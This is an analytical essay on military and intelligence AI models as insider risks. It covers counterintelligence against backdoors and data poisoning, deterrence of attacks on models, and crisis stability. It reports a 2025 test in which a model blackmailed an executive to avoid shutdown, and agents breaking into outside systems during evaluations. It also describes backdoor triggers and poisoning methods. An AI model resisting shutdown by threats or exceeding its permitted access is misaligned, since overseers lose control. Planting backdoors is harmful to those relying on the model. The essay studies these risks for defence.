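Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how little the FBI checked him. He never took a polygraph test or completed a financial disclosure form, and the FBI reinvestigated him once in 25 years. In New York he spent hours in an unmonitored file room, reading about Soviet sources he had no need to know about. Later he searched the FBI's case system for his own name to find out whether he was under suspicion. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation.

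Poor records also hampered the search for the spy. After Moscow arrested two KGB officers who had been working for the FBI, a task force tried and failed to establish which FBI employees had had access to their cases. It therefore investigated none of those employees, and it reported in 1987 that it had no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. In the 1990s the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer instead.

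According to *Be Aware*, a guide on Military.com, services usually detect spies through their own sources inside the foreign service, routine monitoring, a tip from a friend or spouse, or the spy's mistakes. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash in 1990, but a supervisor dismissed his concerns. The FBI identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after a Russian source provided evidence.

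Screening is difficult partly because spies are rare. *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences, a tiny number compared with the millions who have held clearances. If a service has 100,000 cleared staff, five of whom are spies, a check that flags 80% of spies and 1% of everyone else will flag four spies and about 1,000 innocent people. Nobody knows the real detection rate, because lists of known spies leave out those who were never caught.

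### Graves's case for treating models as insiders

Melissa Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that a model holds an insider's position once an agency gives it access to secrets, some discretion over how it does a task, and influence over what people believe, even if it has no motive to betray anyone.

Graves opens with a test that Anthropic ran in June 2025. Researchers gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the 16 models tested in similar scenarios showed some tendency to blackmail. Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model and suggested that the original behaviour came from stories in the training data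 about machines that resist being switched off. Graves replies that, if so, other stories in that data could distort a model's intelligence analysis.

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments and check drafts against professional standards. These systems would influence the intelligence that reaches the president.

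Graves sees a role for counterintelligence only when a system has trusted access, some delegated discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, and its workings are hard to inspect. She classes a hallucination as an accuracy problem, a failed benchmark as a performance problem, and a software vulnerability as a cybersecurity problem. A language model that chooses ten reports from thousands and summarises them meets the conditions for counterintelligence, but the launcher detector probably doesn't because it has almost no discretion.

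The threshold is more useful for choosing which systems to watch than for sorting failures. A summary that leaves out an important unit looks the same whether the cause is a hallucination, a planted instruction or a backdoor. The false report about the Chinese ship apparently began as a hallucination, which Graves would call an accuracy problem, yet it changed what officers believed. Someone has to investigate such a failure before anyone can decide who should handle it.

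To support her argument, she presents Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his means, as insiders who understood the checks on them well enough to influence what those checks revealed. This description fits Ames better than Hanssen. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that Hanssen was often reckless and avoided detection mainly because the FBI's internal security was so poor, so his case mostly supports reviewing models' logs.

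Graves also cites the 1973 war, when Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not attack before it had air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. A model could also rely on a mistaken assumption when it ranks reports. But the Israeli analysts were loyal, and the usual remedy for their error is not counterintelligence but a better method of analysis, such as comparing competing hypotheses.

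The closest parallel she draws is with Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while heading the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of Britain's MI6, and later while serving as MI6's chief liaison officer in Washington. He therefore knew which sources the British and Americans believed and what they were beginning to doubt. A model that helps draft assessments is in a similar position, although it normally has no foreign service to report to, as Philby did.

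Graves would place an AI counterintelligence officer inside the agency, not at the supplier. The officer would check which data each model had used, which intelligence products it had helped write, and whether it behaved differently on high-stakes work than on routine work. The officer would also compare the model's answers with the output of tools that partly translate its internal activity into words, and would recheck each model as threats, training methods and missions changed.

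Checking at fixed intervals would suit models even less than people, since a supplier can replace a model overnight. It would make more sense to tie the clearance to one model file, identified by its hash, and to require a new check whenever the weights, standing instructions or data sources change.

### What personnel security would carry over

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) is by Martin, who used to head the British government's authority on protective security, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and think the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They would describe human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including whether the harm is deliberate, whether an outsider directs it, whether it begins before or after the insider joins, and how much access the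 insider has.

Martin and Mercer expect vetting to change most. Tests, the developer's documentation, the model's reputation and an assessment of its training data would replace identity papers and criminal records. Nearly everything an organisation does after granting access would stay the same, including access controls, monitoring, reporting channels and investigation of leads, though decommissioning would replace disciplinary action. They also suggest using models from different suppliers to check each other's output, much as colleagues may notice when an officer behaves oddly.

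They admit that the evidence on insider risk is weak for both people and AI. Practices carried over to models may therefore never have been properly tested on people. In early 2025 they also thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owners were about to retire it, but Anthropic's test that June produced this behaviour, though only in an invented scenario.

Official US definitions describe an insider as someone with authorised access who does harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that this definition suits models because it doesn't require intent. But most US policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that monitor cleared staff may not cover the models now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

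They recommend testing each model adversarially under the conditions in which an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, blocking harmful actions, and adding controls in case the tests and monitoring both fail. Agencies would define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access. If a model showed one of these behaviours, the agency would contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review.

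Rules and monitoring would probably work better for a model's actions than for its analysis. A rule can forbid a model from copying files to an unapproved address, and software can detect a breach. A rule against slanted summaries is much harder to write, because every summary leaves something out. Graves's proposals deal more directly with slanted summaries.

Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. They accept that behaviour seen in a contrived test may not occur in normal use. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations.

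### Motives, copies and inspection

Because a model has no motives, investigators cannot use clues such as the finances that helped expose Ames. But these clues are unreliable even for people. Hanssen's colleagues saw him as a devout, anti-communist father of six, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the usual motives did not fully explain his conduct. A regular review of what he was reading might have exposed him sooner, and agencies can review a model's access in the same way.

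An intelligence service can suspend one suspected officer while everyone else keeps working, but a backdoor affects every copy of a model, so revoking the model's access takes the tool away from every analyst at once. Managers would be tempted to wait for firmer proof before doing so. An agency could make suspension less disruptive by keeping an unrelated second model ready.

Copies also make investigation easier. Graves points out that an agency can pause, copy and interrogate a model in ways impossible with an officer. An investigator could give two fresh copies the same 40 reports, changing only the name of the country, and compare the summaries. Unlike an officer interviewed twice, the second copy would retain nothing from the first run. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a language model in a day, given enough resources. But a backdoor stays inactive in every run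 that lacks its trigger, and an agency that only rents access to a commercial model may be unable to examine its internal activity.

Agencies buy such a model because it can search more material than any person, and need-to-know rules conflict with that purpose. Using separate copies helps here too. An agency can run one copy on reports about Russia and another on reports about China, with no shared memory between them, whereas a human officer who moves from one desk to the other still knows the first desk's secrets.

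### Planted backdoors and unprompted misbehaviour

US law and policy treat counterintelligence as work against an adversary. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on American intelligence, defines it as work to identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt or protect against espionage, sabotage and similar activities on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons (quoted in Baker 2018, *Artificial Intelligence*). This definition covers protecting a model against a backdoor planted by an enemy service, but not against misbehaviour learned in ordinary training, although a model that misbehaves for that reason can still count as an insider risk.

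Counterintelligence is more useful against a planted backdoor because someone had to plant it. Investigators can question whoever handled the data, such as the contractor's employee who added yellow squares to the training pictures. A source in the enemy's service might also reveal the operation, as a Russian source exposed Hanssen.

The defender can also exploit a backdoor after finding it. If the detector overlooks launchers that carry a yellow square, the defender can quietly install a clean detector and search its pictures for yellow squares. The squares then mark the vehicles the enemy most wants to hide. This works only while the enemy believes the backdoor is still in place.

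Nobody plants unprompted misbehaviour, so searching for a culprit would waste time and might ruin an innocent person's career, as the FBI's pursuit of the CIA officer nearly did. Baker warns that counterintelligence officers can easily chase plots that do not exist. Monitoring and limits on access still reduce the harm, but developers have to correct the cause. Tests are also more likely to reveal an unprompted tendency than a planted one, because no attacker has chosen a trigger to hide it during testing.

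Counterintelligence methods therefore work better on a model that an adversary has turned than on one that misbehaves on its own. An agency may not know at first which kind it has, so it would be sensible to preserve the model, its inputs and its training records before retraining it. They may be the only evidence of an enemy operation.

### A backdoor discovered after six months

Suppose an agency has used a language model for six months to summarise reports, producing 400 summaries a day, or about 72,000 in all. A defector then reveals that an enemy service planted a backdoor in the model, which makes it leave a particular missile brigade out of the summary whenever a report contains a certain odd phrase.

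Replacing every copy with a clean model protects future summaries from the backdoor. If investigators find out how the backdoor got in, the agency can also close that route. Neither step corrects what the old model has already written, so the damage assessment has to reopen much of the past work.

| What to reopen | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Summaries of reports that contain the phrase | The brigade is missing |
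| Assessments and briefings based on them, including those sent to allies | They may understate the threat or place the brigade elsewhere |
| Later summaries that drew on earlier ones | They may repeat the omission even where the phrase is absent |
| Collection plans | The agency may have moved satellites or agents away from the brigade |
| Ratings of human sources | A source who reported the brigade may have lost credibility because nothing seemed to confirm it |
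| Other models | Some may have learned from the faulty summaries or share the same poisoned data |

If the agency saved every input, it can rerun the model's work, which was impossible with Ames or Hanssen. Staff search the inputs for the phrase and find it in, say, 900 cases. They delete the phrase, run the old model several times on each case to allow for random variation, and compare the results with the original summaries. If the brigade reappears in 300 cases, analysts can trace those 300 into finished assessments.

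The task is much harder if the defector doesn't know the phrase. Checking 720 summaries at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300 bad ones, but would find only three on average. A rerun also could not recover pictures that the agency never took because it believed the brigade was somewhere else.

The Ames case shows how slow the later steps can be. Deutch, then director of the CIA, said in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) that a team of analysts and operations officers worked for a year and a half. Because Ames had told Moscow who its traitors were, the KGB could feed Washington chosen information through agents it controlled. According to a memorandum the CIA released in 2017, the team planned to review reporting from the compromised sources for signs of adulteration, then work with its recipients to judge its effect.

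The assessment identified 35 reports that the CIA had passed on without properly disclosing that they came from Soviet double agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995). Another 60 came from agents under suspicion. Three of the 95 had gone to the president. Deutch said the reports could have influenced weapons programmes worth billions of dollars, but that the real cost was hard to determine. Two senators complained that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports containing double agents' information and that the State Department had not taken part in the survey of people who had read them.

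An agency with 300 faulty summaries would face the same difficulty, and its readers might not know which passages a model had written. The agency would need to have recorded from the first day which passages came from a model and who received each product. The FBI's task force of the 1980s failed because it lacked similar records.

The agency also has to decide whom to tell. Reports containing the phrase may lead the agency to documents the enemy planted or altered, but only while the enemy keeps using the phrase. Telling allies makes a leak more likely, but an ally that isn't told may go on planning as if the brigade were not there.

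## Whether attacks on military models can be deterred

An agency that traces a backdoor to a foreign service may want to punish that service to deter another attempt. It would be better if the expectation of punishment had stopped the service from planting the backdoor at all. Such deterrence works, as Nye explains in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), by making the other side believe that it will lose more from an act than it can expect to gain.

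### What deterrence requires

The strategist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's ability to do harm (Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). A launcher detector that resists patterned panels protects its owners even if the enemy has never heard of it, but it deters the enemy from making panels only if the enemy believes they would fail.

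Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), thought the hardest part of deterrence was communicating one's own intentions, because a government may not want to carry out its threat when the time comes. One solution is to give up the choice, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. In October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full. Nobody could have overlooked such a launch. But a government may mistake an attack on a military model for a software fault, so it can hardly commit itself in the same way to punishing one.

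In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), Mallory collected the conditions for deterrence from the classic texts. The threat has to be clear, timely and credible. The adversary has to know about it, value something the deterrer can harm, care about risk and act at least partly rationally. The deterrer needs enough warning to respond before the aggression is complete, and its response should look proportionate. Aggressors often deliberately blur the situation, for instance by acting through proxies, to delay a response and make it look unjustified.

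States that attack military models usually meet the conditions for deterrence that concern the adversary, since they have economies and armed forces to lose. The conditions about warning, clarity and credibility are harder to meet.

### The attacker's choice as a comparison

Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, divides an attacker's calculation into four parts: the benefits, the chance of achieving them, the costs that the defender would impose, and the chance that it would impose them. For attacks on models it helps to split the last part in two, because the victim has to identify an attacker before it can respond. Adding the cost of mounting the attack gives a simple rule. The attacker refrains when

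p·B < K + q·r·C

B is the attacker's benefit from a successful attack, p is the probability of success, and K is the cost of mounting the attack. The victim has probability q of establishing both that there was an attack and who was behind it. If it does, it responds with probability r, and the response inflicts a loss of C on the attacker.

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 100, p = 0.5, K = 5, q = 0.2, r = 0.5 and C = 200. The attacker expects to gain 0.5 × 100 = 50 and lose 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 25, so attacking is worthwhile. If a more robust model lowers p to 0.2, the expected gain falls to 20 and the attacker refrains. The attacker also refrains if q rises to 0.5, which raises the expected loss to 55. Lowering p is deterrence by denial, while raising q, r or C strengthens deterrence by punishment.

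Denial alone requires a very good defence when attacks cost little. Without punishment, the attacker in this example refrains only if p is below 5%. Glaser considers this a general weakness of denial, and expects it to be worse for cyberattacks because they cost almost nothing to launch. Repeated attempts make denial harder still, since an attack that rarely works on the first try, such as a prompt injection, may work by the tenth. K may also be falling. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI agents to relieve the shortage of experts that has held back cyberattacks, and such agents could probably help people attack models too.

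Denial and punishment can reinforce each other, because a failed attack is easier to discover than a successful one. If an analyst recognises a launcher despite its panels, the victim has found both the launcher and evidence of the attempt. Suppose the victim traces 30% of failed attacks and 10% of successful ones. With p at 0.5, q is 0.2, as before. If denial lowers p to 0.2, q rises to 0.26. The attacker's expected loss grows from 25 to 31, while the expected gain shrinks to 20.

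An older formula by Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces, counts the benefit (B) only if nobody retaliates. That suits an invasion, which retaliation might reverse, better than it suits a disguise, because an attacker whose launcher has slipped past a drone keeps the benefit even if the victim later imposes sanctions. Schaub (2009) points out that an adversary compares the value of defying a threat with the value of complying. B therefore has to include any loss that the attack would avert. A state whose launchers are about to become visible to a rival's new detector has more to gain from an attack than one whose launchers are already safe.

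### Telling an attack from a fault

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators often find a program that doesn't belong on the server or a login from an unusual place, and they try to find out who was responsible. When a model makes an error, they first have to establish whether anyone attacked it, because models also fail in fog, when shown unfamiliar vehicles, and for reasons nobody can explain.

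Suppose that attacks cause 2% of a detector's known errors, and that a forensic test flags 80% of attacks and 10% of ordinary faults. Out of 10,000 errors, attacks cause 200, and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 ordinary faults. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged errors, or about 14%, are therefore attacks, so a government that retaliated after every flag would usually be responding to an ordinary fault.

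A second test of the same quality would raise the figure to about 57% for errors that both tests flagged, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But both tests would flag only 128 of the 200 attacks. A detector that made half as many ordinary errors would also help, because a single flag would then indicate an attack about 25% of the time.

Investigators can also look for patterns across many errors. Suppose the detector normally misses 5% of launchers, and other sources reveal that it missed six of one brigade's 20. If the errors were independent, six or more misses would occur by chance in about one in 3,000 such groups. But the cause might be new paint or a habit of parking under trees rather than an attack. A captured panel would be much stronger evidence of an attack. Poisoned data may leave no evidence as clear, because a false label looks the same whether the labeller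 was bribed or made a mistake.

Whyte (2020), in *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects*, warns that interference with AI may look even less aggressive than spying. In one example, malicious software slowly increases the traffic to certain computers at quiet hours, until the model guarding the network learns to treat the heavier traffic as normal. He also suggests that an adversary could skew NATO's analysis by adding decoy vehicles to its own manoeuvres. An army that does this doesn't break into any system and may never leave its own territory, so other governments would probably consider a threat to punish it unreasonable.

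The q in the comparison is therefore the product of several probabilities. If the victim notices half of the errors that attacks cause, recognises half of those as attacks and then identifies the attacker 80% of the time, q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. In this example, the attack is worthwhile for the attacker until q reaches 0.45. Perfect identification would raise q only to 0.25, while noticing every error would raise it to 0.4. Spot checks and saved inputs may therefore do more for deterrence than better methods of tracing hackers.

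### Naming the attacker

Glaser thinks most experts exaggerate how hard it is to identify an attacker. A state that damages another's economy to extract concessions has to make demands, and so identifies itself. A state that attacks military systems will probably do so during a crisis or war, when the victim has an obvious suspect. The argument about demands doesn't apply to most attacks on models, which are meant to go unnoticed. The argument about crises is stronger, but it holds only if the victim notices the attack. Glaser also warns that a third party could attack during someone else's crisis and let the obvious suspect take the blame.

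Nye argues that attribution is a matter of degree and that the standard of proof depends on the audience. The victim's government wants high confidence before it retaliates, but it can use spies and intercepts as well as computer forensics. The attacker knows what it did but not how much the victim can find out, so even imperfect attribution may deter it. The public at home and abroad may want to see the evidence.

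The first suspect in a cyberattack can be the wrong one. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but in 2015 the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang. Proving who was responsible can also reveal secrets. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the US government blamed North Korea but at first withheld much of its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the claim. Their doubts lessened only when a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, which exposed a sensitive source. Similarly, a government whose detector was fooled might have to publish the pattern and the model's response to convince outsiders, which would show every other enemy a pattern that works.

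### Secrecy and credible threats

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling observes that brute force succeeds when it is used, while the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve. Unlike a missile, which can stay in reserve for decades, an adversarial pattern may stop working the next time the rival retrains its model, even if nobody has ever used it.

Suppose a government threatens to blind a rival's detectors if the rival attacks the government's detectors. Armies can display conventional weapons by buying them, testing them and using them in exercises. Glaser notes that offensive cyber capabilities may be invisible to the adversary and untested against its systems, and the same is true of attacks on models. The government could prove that its attack works by sending the rival a picture with a pattern that fools the rival's detector, but the rival would then retrain the detector.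 If the government keeps the pattern secret, the rival has only the government's word that the attack works.

This dilemma is probably milder for models than for ordinary software, because retraining a model against one pattern leaves many others effective. A state that has shown one working pattern can plausibly claim that it can compute more. It could also defeat its own equipment in public trials, which would demonstrate general skill without revealing a particular attack. Neither approach would prove that it can defeat a classified detector it has never examined.

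Governments can also threaten non-cyber responses, such as sanctions or conventional strikes. Glaser argues that the punishment need not resemble the original attack, and that conventional strikes are easier to demonstrate and predict. But an adversary is more likely to recognise a cyber response as retaliation for its own cyberattack, and a cyber response may be less likely to widen the conflict. Few adversaries would believe a threat of conventional strikes if they had only hung panels on their own vehicles to fool a model.

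Secrecy helps denial, though, because the p in the comparison is the attacker's estimate, and an attacker who has never tested its panels on the enemy's detector has to guess. Even after RAND's black-box results, a cautious planner could not count on success. Mallory reports a general preference for denial over punishment because denial relies on control of the situation, while punishment requires continuous coercion.

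A defender still has to let the enemy know that its defences are good, preferably without revealing how to beat them. Random inspection suits this purpose because announcing it doesn't show the enemy how to avoid it. For example, an army can announce that its analysts examine a random sample of the pictures in which its detector finds nothing.

### Persistent engagement

Some strategists have concluded that deterrence is the wrong basis for security in cyberspace. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that strategy should reflect the constant contact between states' networks. According to a summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses, their alternative is to replace the threat of force with continuous cyber operations. In *Cyber Persistence and National Security* (2023), Fischerkeller argues that nuclear security depends on what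 the adversary thinks, conventional security on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and security in cyberspace on keeping the initiative through continuous campaigns whose effects stay below the use of force.

US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018, calling it "persistent engagement". Its staff operate in foreign networks to watch attacks being prepared and disrupt them, which should make attacks harder to carry out. According to Whyte, its supporters also hope that each side will learn from repeated encounters what the other tolerates, leading to an "agreed competition" with known limits.

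Whyte supports neither a return to classic deterrence nor complete reliance on persistent engagement. One of his concerns is that states practicing persistent engagement can communicate only through their operations. They treat spying as acceptable, but an intruder copying training data may look much like one changing it. If states regard poisoning as intolerable, they will have to make that clear and distinguish it from spying, either openly or by example.

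Disruption also works only if the adversary finds it hard to recover, and Whyte expects AI to make rebuilding easier. He adds that each operation gives the adversary examples of how the other side behaves, and software can learn from these how to avoid the next one. An adversary might welcome some clashes as a chance to train its defences or to plant false patterns in its opponent's data. Defenders who cannot be sure their own models are intact would then struggle to judge whether the strategy is working.

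Later writers have continued the argument without settling it. *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (SAIS Review, 2022) contrasts cyber persistence theory with the "layered cyber deterrence" that a US congressional commission proposed in March 2020. The two can overlap in practice, and Whyte describes persistent engagement as the layer on which the others rest. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* claims that the crises and armed conflicts early critics feared have not happened. That claim comes from supporters of the strategy and concerns hacking in general, so it is weak evidence about poisoning, which perhaps neither side has noticed.

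Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have nearly always been tactical because attackers lacked experts, struggled to predict effects and had to work within complex secrecy rules. If AI removes some of these constraints, past restraint may be a poor guide to future behavior.

The usefulness of persistent engagement against attacks on models depends on the route of attack. Cyber Command might discover a plan to break into a labelling company, or disrupt servers that hold stolen weights. It can do nothing about a panel that a crew bolts to a lorry, and very little about an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed in person.

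### A proposal to poison rivals' models covertly

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point in June 2025, argues that American agencies should corrupt the training data of Chinese, Russian and other hostile military models before a war. An enemy drone might then fail to identify American vehicles. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer who wrote the paper in his own name, prefers small, cumulative changes or backdoors. He thinks using a compromised engineer on the adversary's side would offer the best chance of success, but would also be the hardest and riskiest method.

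Conti bases his legal case on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government openly acknowledging its role. Such action requires a signed presidential finding and notification of Congress. He also cites a Pentagon manual, DoDM 5240.01, which lets defence intelligence units operate in cyberspace below the level of armed conflict if they comply with Executive Order 12333, and special-operations doctrine on "preparation of the environment", meaning secret work that creates favourable conditions for a later operation. He would have an intelligence agency lead, with technical help from the Pentagon, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for such cooperation.

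This argument depends mainly on the presidential finding. Conti concedes that the manual defines no specific cyber techniques, and permission to gather intelligence does not obviously include permission to sabotage. The Pentagon may not need a finding for operations it carries out through networks, because Title 50 excludes traditional military activities from its definition of covert action, and since 2018 Congress has counted clandestine military cyber operations among them. Bribing an engineer would probably not qualify. Even an operation authorized under American law may be unlawful internationally. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, but Nye quotes a commander of US Cyber Command who said that states have not agreed on what a use of force is, in cyberspace or outside it.

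The law of armed conflict does not formally apply to covert poisoning in peacetime, but Conti would follow its principles as a matter of policy. Planners would poison only models with military uses, design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, and act only if they expected a concrete advantage. He describes that advantage cautiously, saying only that poisoning may make misidentification more likely.

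Civilian harm is the most serious objection. A model that no longer reliably recognises American vehicles may also misidentify other things, and the enemy may connect it to weapons. Conti recognises that a corrupted system could kill civilians and that the adversary would try to blame Washington. He relies on narrow triggers to prevent such deaths. But an agency that cannot run the enemy's finished model cannot check how narrow the trigger is, and later training may change the model's behaviour in unintended ways.

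Conti does not directly examine spillover, although he mentions American dependence on open, commercial and foreign data. If an agency plants false pictures or texts in a public collection, anyone may train on them, including allies, hospitals and the Pentagon's own suppliers. An American model trained on that collection might acquire the same backdoor. Title 50 also forbids covert action intended to influence American public opinion or media. Spillover would be unintended, but an agency that spread false text on the web could not easily keep it out of American chatbots. Both problems are much smaller if an agent alters a closed military dataset.

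Conti accepts that rivals could retaliate with the same methods, and says that American reliance on outside data makes the United States particularly vulnerable. He concludes that the country should develop defences and offensive capabilities together. China and Russia may already be working on such attacks, so American restraint might not protect American models. But if an American operation were exposed, the United States would find it harder to persuade other governments that poisoning deserves punishment. Exposure could also damage trust in AI systems worldwide, a risk that Conti acknowledges and considers acceptable.

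Even if the proposal succeeded, it would do little to deter adversaries. A backdoor cannot deter an adversary that does not know about it, and disclosing it would prompt a search for it. Conti expects poisoning to weaken rivals' confidence in their own AI and push some of them back to slower human decisions, but this requires them to suspect tampering, and suspicion alone might have much the same effect without any poisoned data.

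### Peacetime and open war

In peacetime, a state can treat the poisoning of its datasets or the bribing of its engineers as espionage or sabotage. It can arrest people, expel diplomats or impose sanctions, and these responses may harm the attacker more than the operation helped it. The state's main difficulty is detecting the operation.

War leaves little doubt about who is responsible for an attack, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation. Glaser notes that retaliation may not add much to the harm the attacker already suffers in a war that is under way. In the illustrative comparison, suppose that q rises to 0.9 and r to 1, while C falls to 10 because the victim is already using most of its weapons. The attacker then expects to lose only 5 + 9 = 14, compared with a gain of 50. The victim can still discourage the attack through denial.

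Soldiers also expect such attacks in war. Glaser argues that both sides will probably regard cyberattacks on military forces as part of conventional fighting, as they already do electronic warfare. He sees no reason to respond differently to damage to a command system because it came from a cyberattack rather than a bomb. An army whose detector misses a disguised launcher has about the same grounds for complaint as one whose pilots were tricked into bombing an inflatable tank.

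The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by deceiving them into believing that the law protects the attacker. A panel that makes a detector classify a launcher as a lorry is therefore lawful. A panel that makes it classify the launcher as an ambulance, so that the crew can approach and fire, is much harder to defend, although lawyers could dispute whether the prohibition covers deceiving a program rather than a person. Putting a false launcher pattern on an occupied house to draw enemy fire would also endanger people whom the law protects.

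Glaser advises governments to deter war itself, since separate threats against each disguise or jammed sensor would deter little during a war. An adversary that expects to lose may stay at peace even if it can fool some of its opponent's models. But neither side knows how many of its own models the other has compromised. This makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, and Glaser warns that such uncertainty can make war more likely.

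## Whether attacks on military models make crises more dangerous

Uncertainty about which models still work also matters before a war begins. In a crisis, each side increasingly uses software to judge whether the other is about to attack. Strategic stability means that rivals in a crisis have little incentive to strike first or escalate. Two 2026 studies reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether attacks on military models threaten this stability.

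### Two studies and the word "new"

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, notes that most research on AI and strategy concentrates on the benefits of systems that work. It analyses five scenarios to illustrate the range of effects that attacks on military AI could have. Such scenarios can show how an attack might lead to a crisis, but not how likely that is.

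RAND Europe identified five ways that attacks on military AI could threaten strategic stability. If others believe that British models are easy to fool, enemies and allies will have less faith in British defence. Attacks on AI may favour the offence over the defence. A government may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack or to identify the attacker, which leaves room for miscalculation and mistrust. Non-state groups can also obtain the technology, which adds to the list of suspects. Finally, where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems, an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally hit nuclear ones. RAND Europe concluded that governments should treat such attacks as a risk to strategic stability, and not leave them to specialists in cybersecurity or AI testing.

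Kunertova wrote the other study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which worked on it with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and published it in March. She surveyed open documents, interviewed experts, held an off-the-record workshop in Washington and built scenarios from the results. The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spread misinformation to confuse algorithms, cut undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing hardware.

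Workshop participants also discussed how NATO should respond to a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of fast, lethal, AI-enabled drones. Most began with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They found it unacceptable to set off a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to burn out the drones' electronics. They judged that escalation depended on the target, physical damage and casualties, and hardly at all on whether the attacker used AI.

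Kunertova's scenarios combine two variables: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether rivals feel more threatened by it.

| | Rivals feel no more threatened | Rivals feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | Guarded opportunism (most plausible) | Brave new world (less likely but most dangerous) |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | AI fatigue (least likely) | Minority report |

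In the "guarded opportunism" scenario, Russia keeps cutting cables and intruding into data centres, but sound engineering limits the damage. In "brave new world", autonomous systems fight too fast for people to intervene, and states develop nuclear weapons meant to disable electronics. In "minority report", hype leads leaders to overestimate a rival's AI and mistake that rival's routine exercises for cover for a first strike.

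Kunertova claims that military AI adds no new kind of vulnerability to existing cyber risks. Her claim is about how an enemy can interfere, while RAND Europe's is about the results and which officials should deal with them, so both can be true. Kunertova also writes that interference may have greater consequences once forces depend on AI, that it is hard to distinguish from system failure, and that losing information in a crisis makes misperception more likely. These points closely match RAND Europe's finding about ambiguity. Her comparison with cyber risks fits the launcher's panels less well, though a deception planner would still find them familiar.

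A more substantial dispute is whether attacks on AI favour the offence. In support of this claim, the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* observes that an attack often takes less expertise than designing and training the system, and that making AI more robust often reduces its performance. However, attacks that are easy to mount do not necessarily work, and Zhang and colleagues judged many attacks designed to hide objects impractical. Beliefs about the balance between offence and defence may matter as much as the balance itself. RAND argued in 2018 that the perceived potential of AI affects deterrence whether or not the capability exists.

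The Baltic exercise is weaker evidence on this question than it may seem, because its participants knew that an attack was under way, whereas a government with a malfunctioning warning model would not.

Both studies rely on scenarios and expert judgement, and neither reports a crisis that began with an attack on a model. The closest public event is the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, apparently caused by a chatbot's error rather than an attack. Officials discovered the error only minutes before the operation was due to start, according to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, a Japanese magazine article that retells CNN's report.

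### How a miscount could lead to an alert

Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute over an island. A uses a model to count the missile launchers at B's bases in satellite pictures, because launchers that leave their bases may be about to fire. One evening the model counts 6 launchers where it counted 24 the day before. The other 18 are still there, but B's crews have pulled new covers over them because a storm is coming, and the model's training data included no covered launchers.

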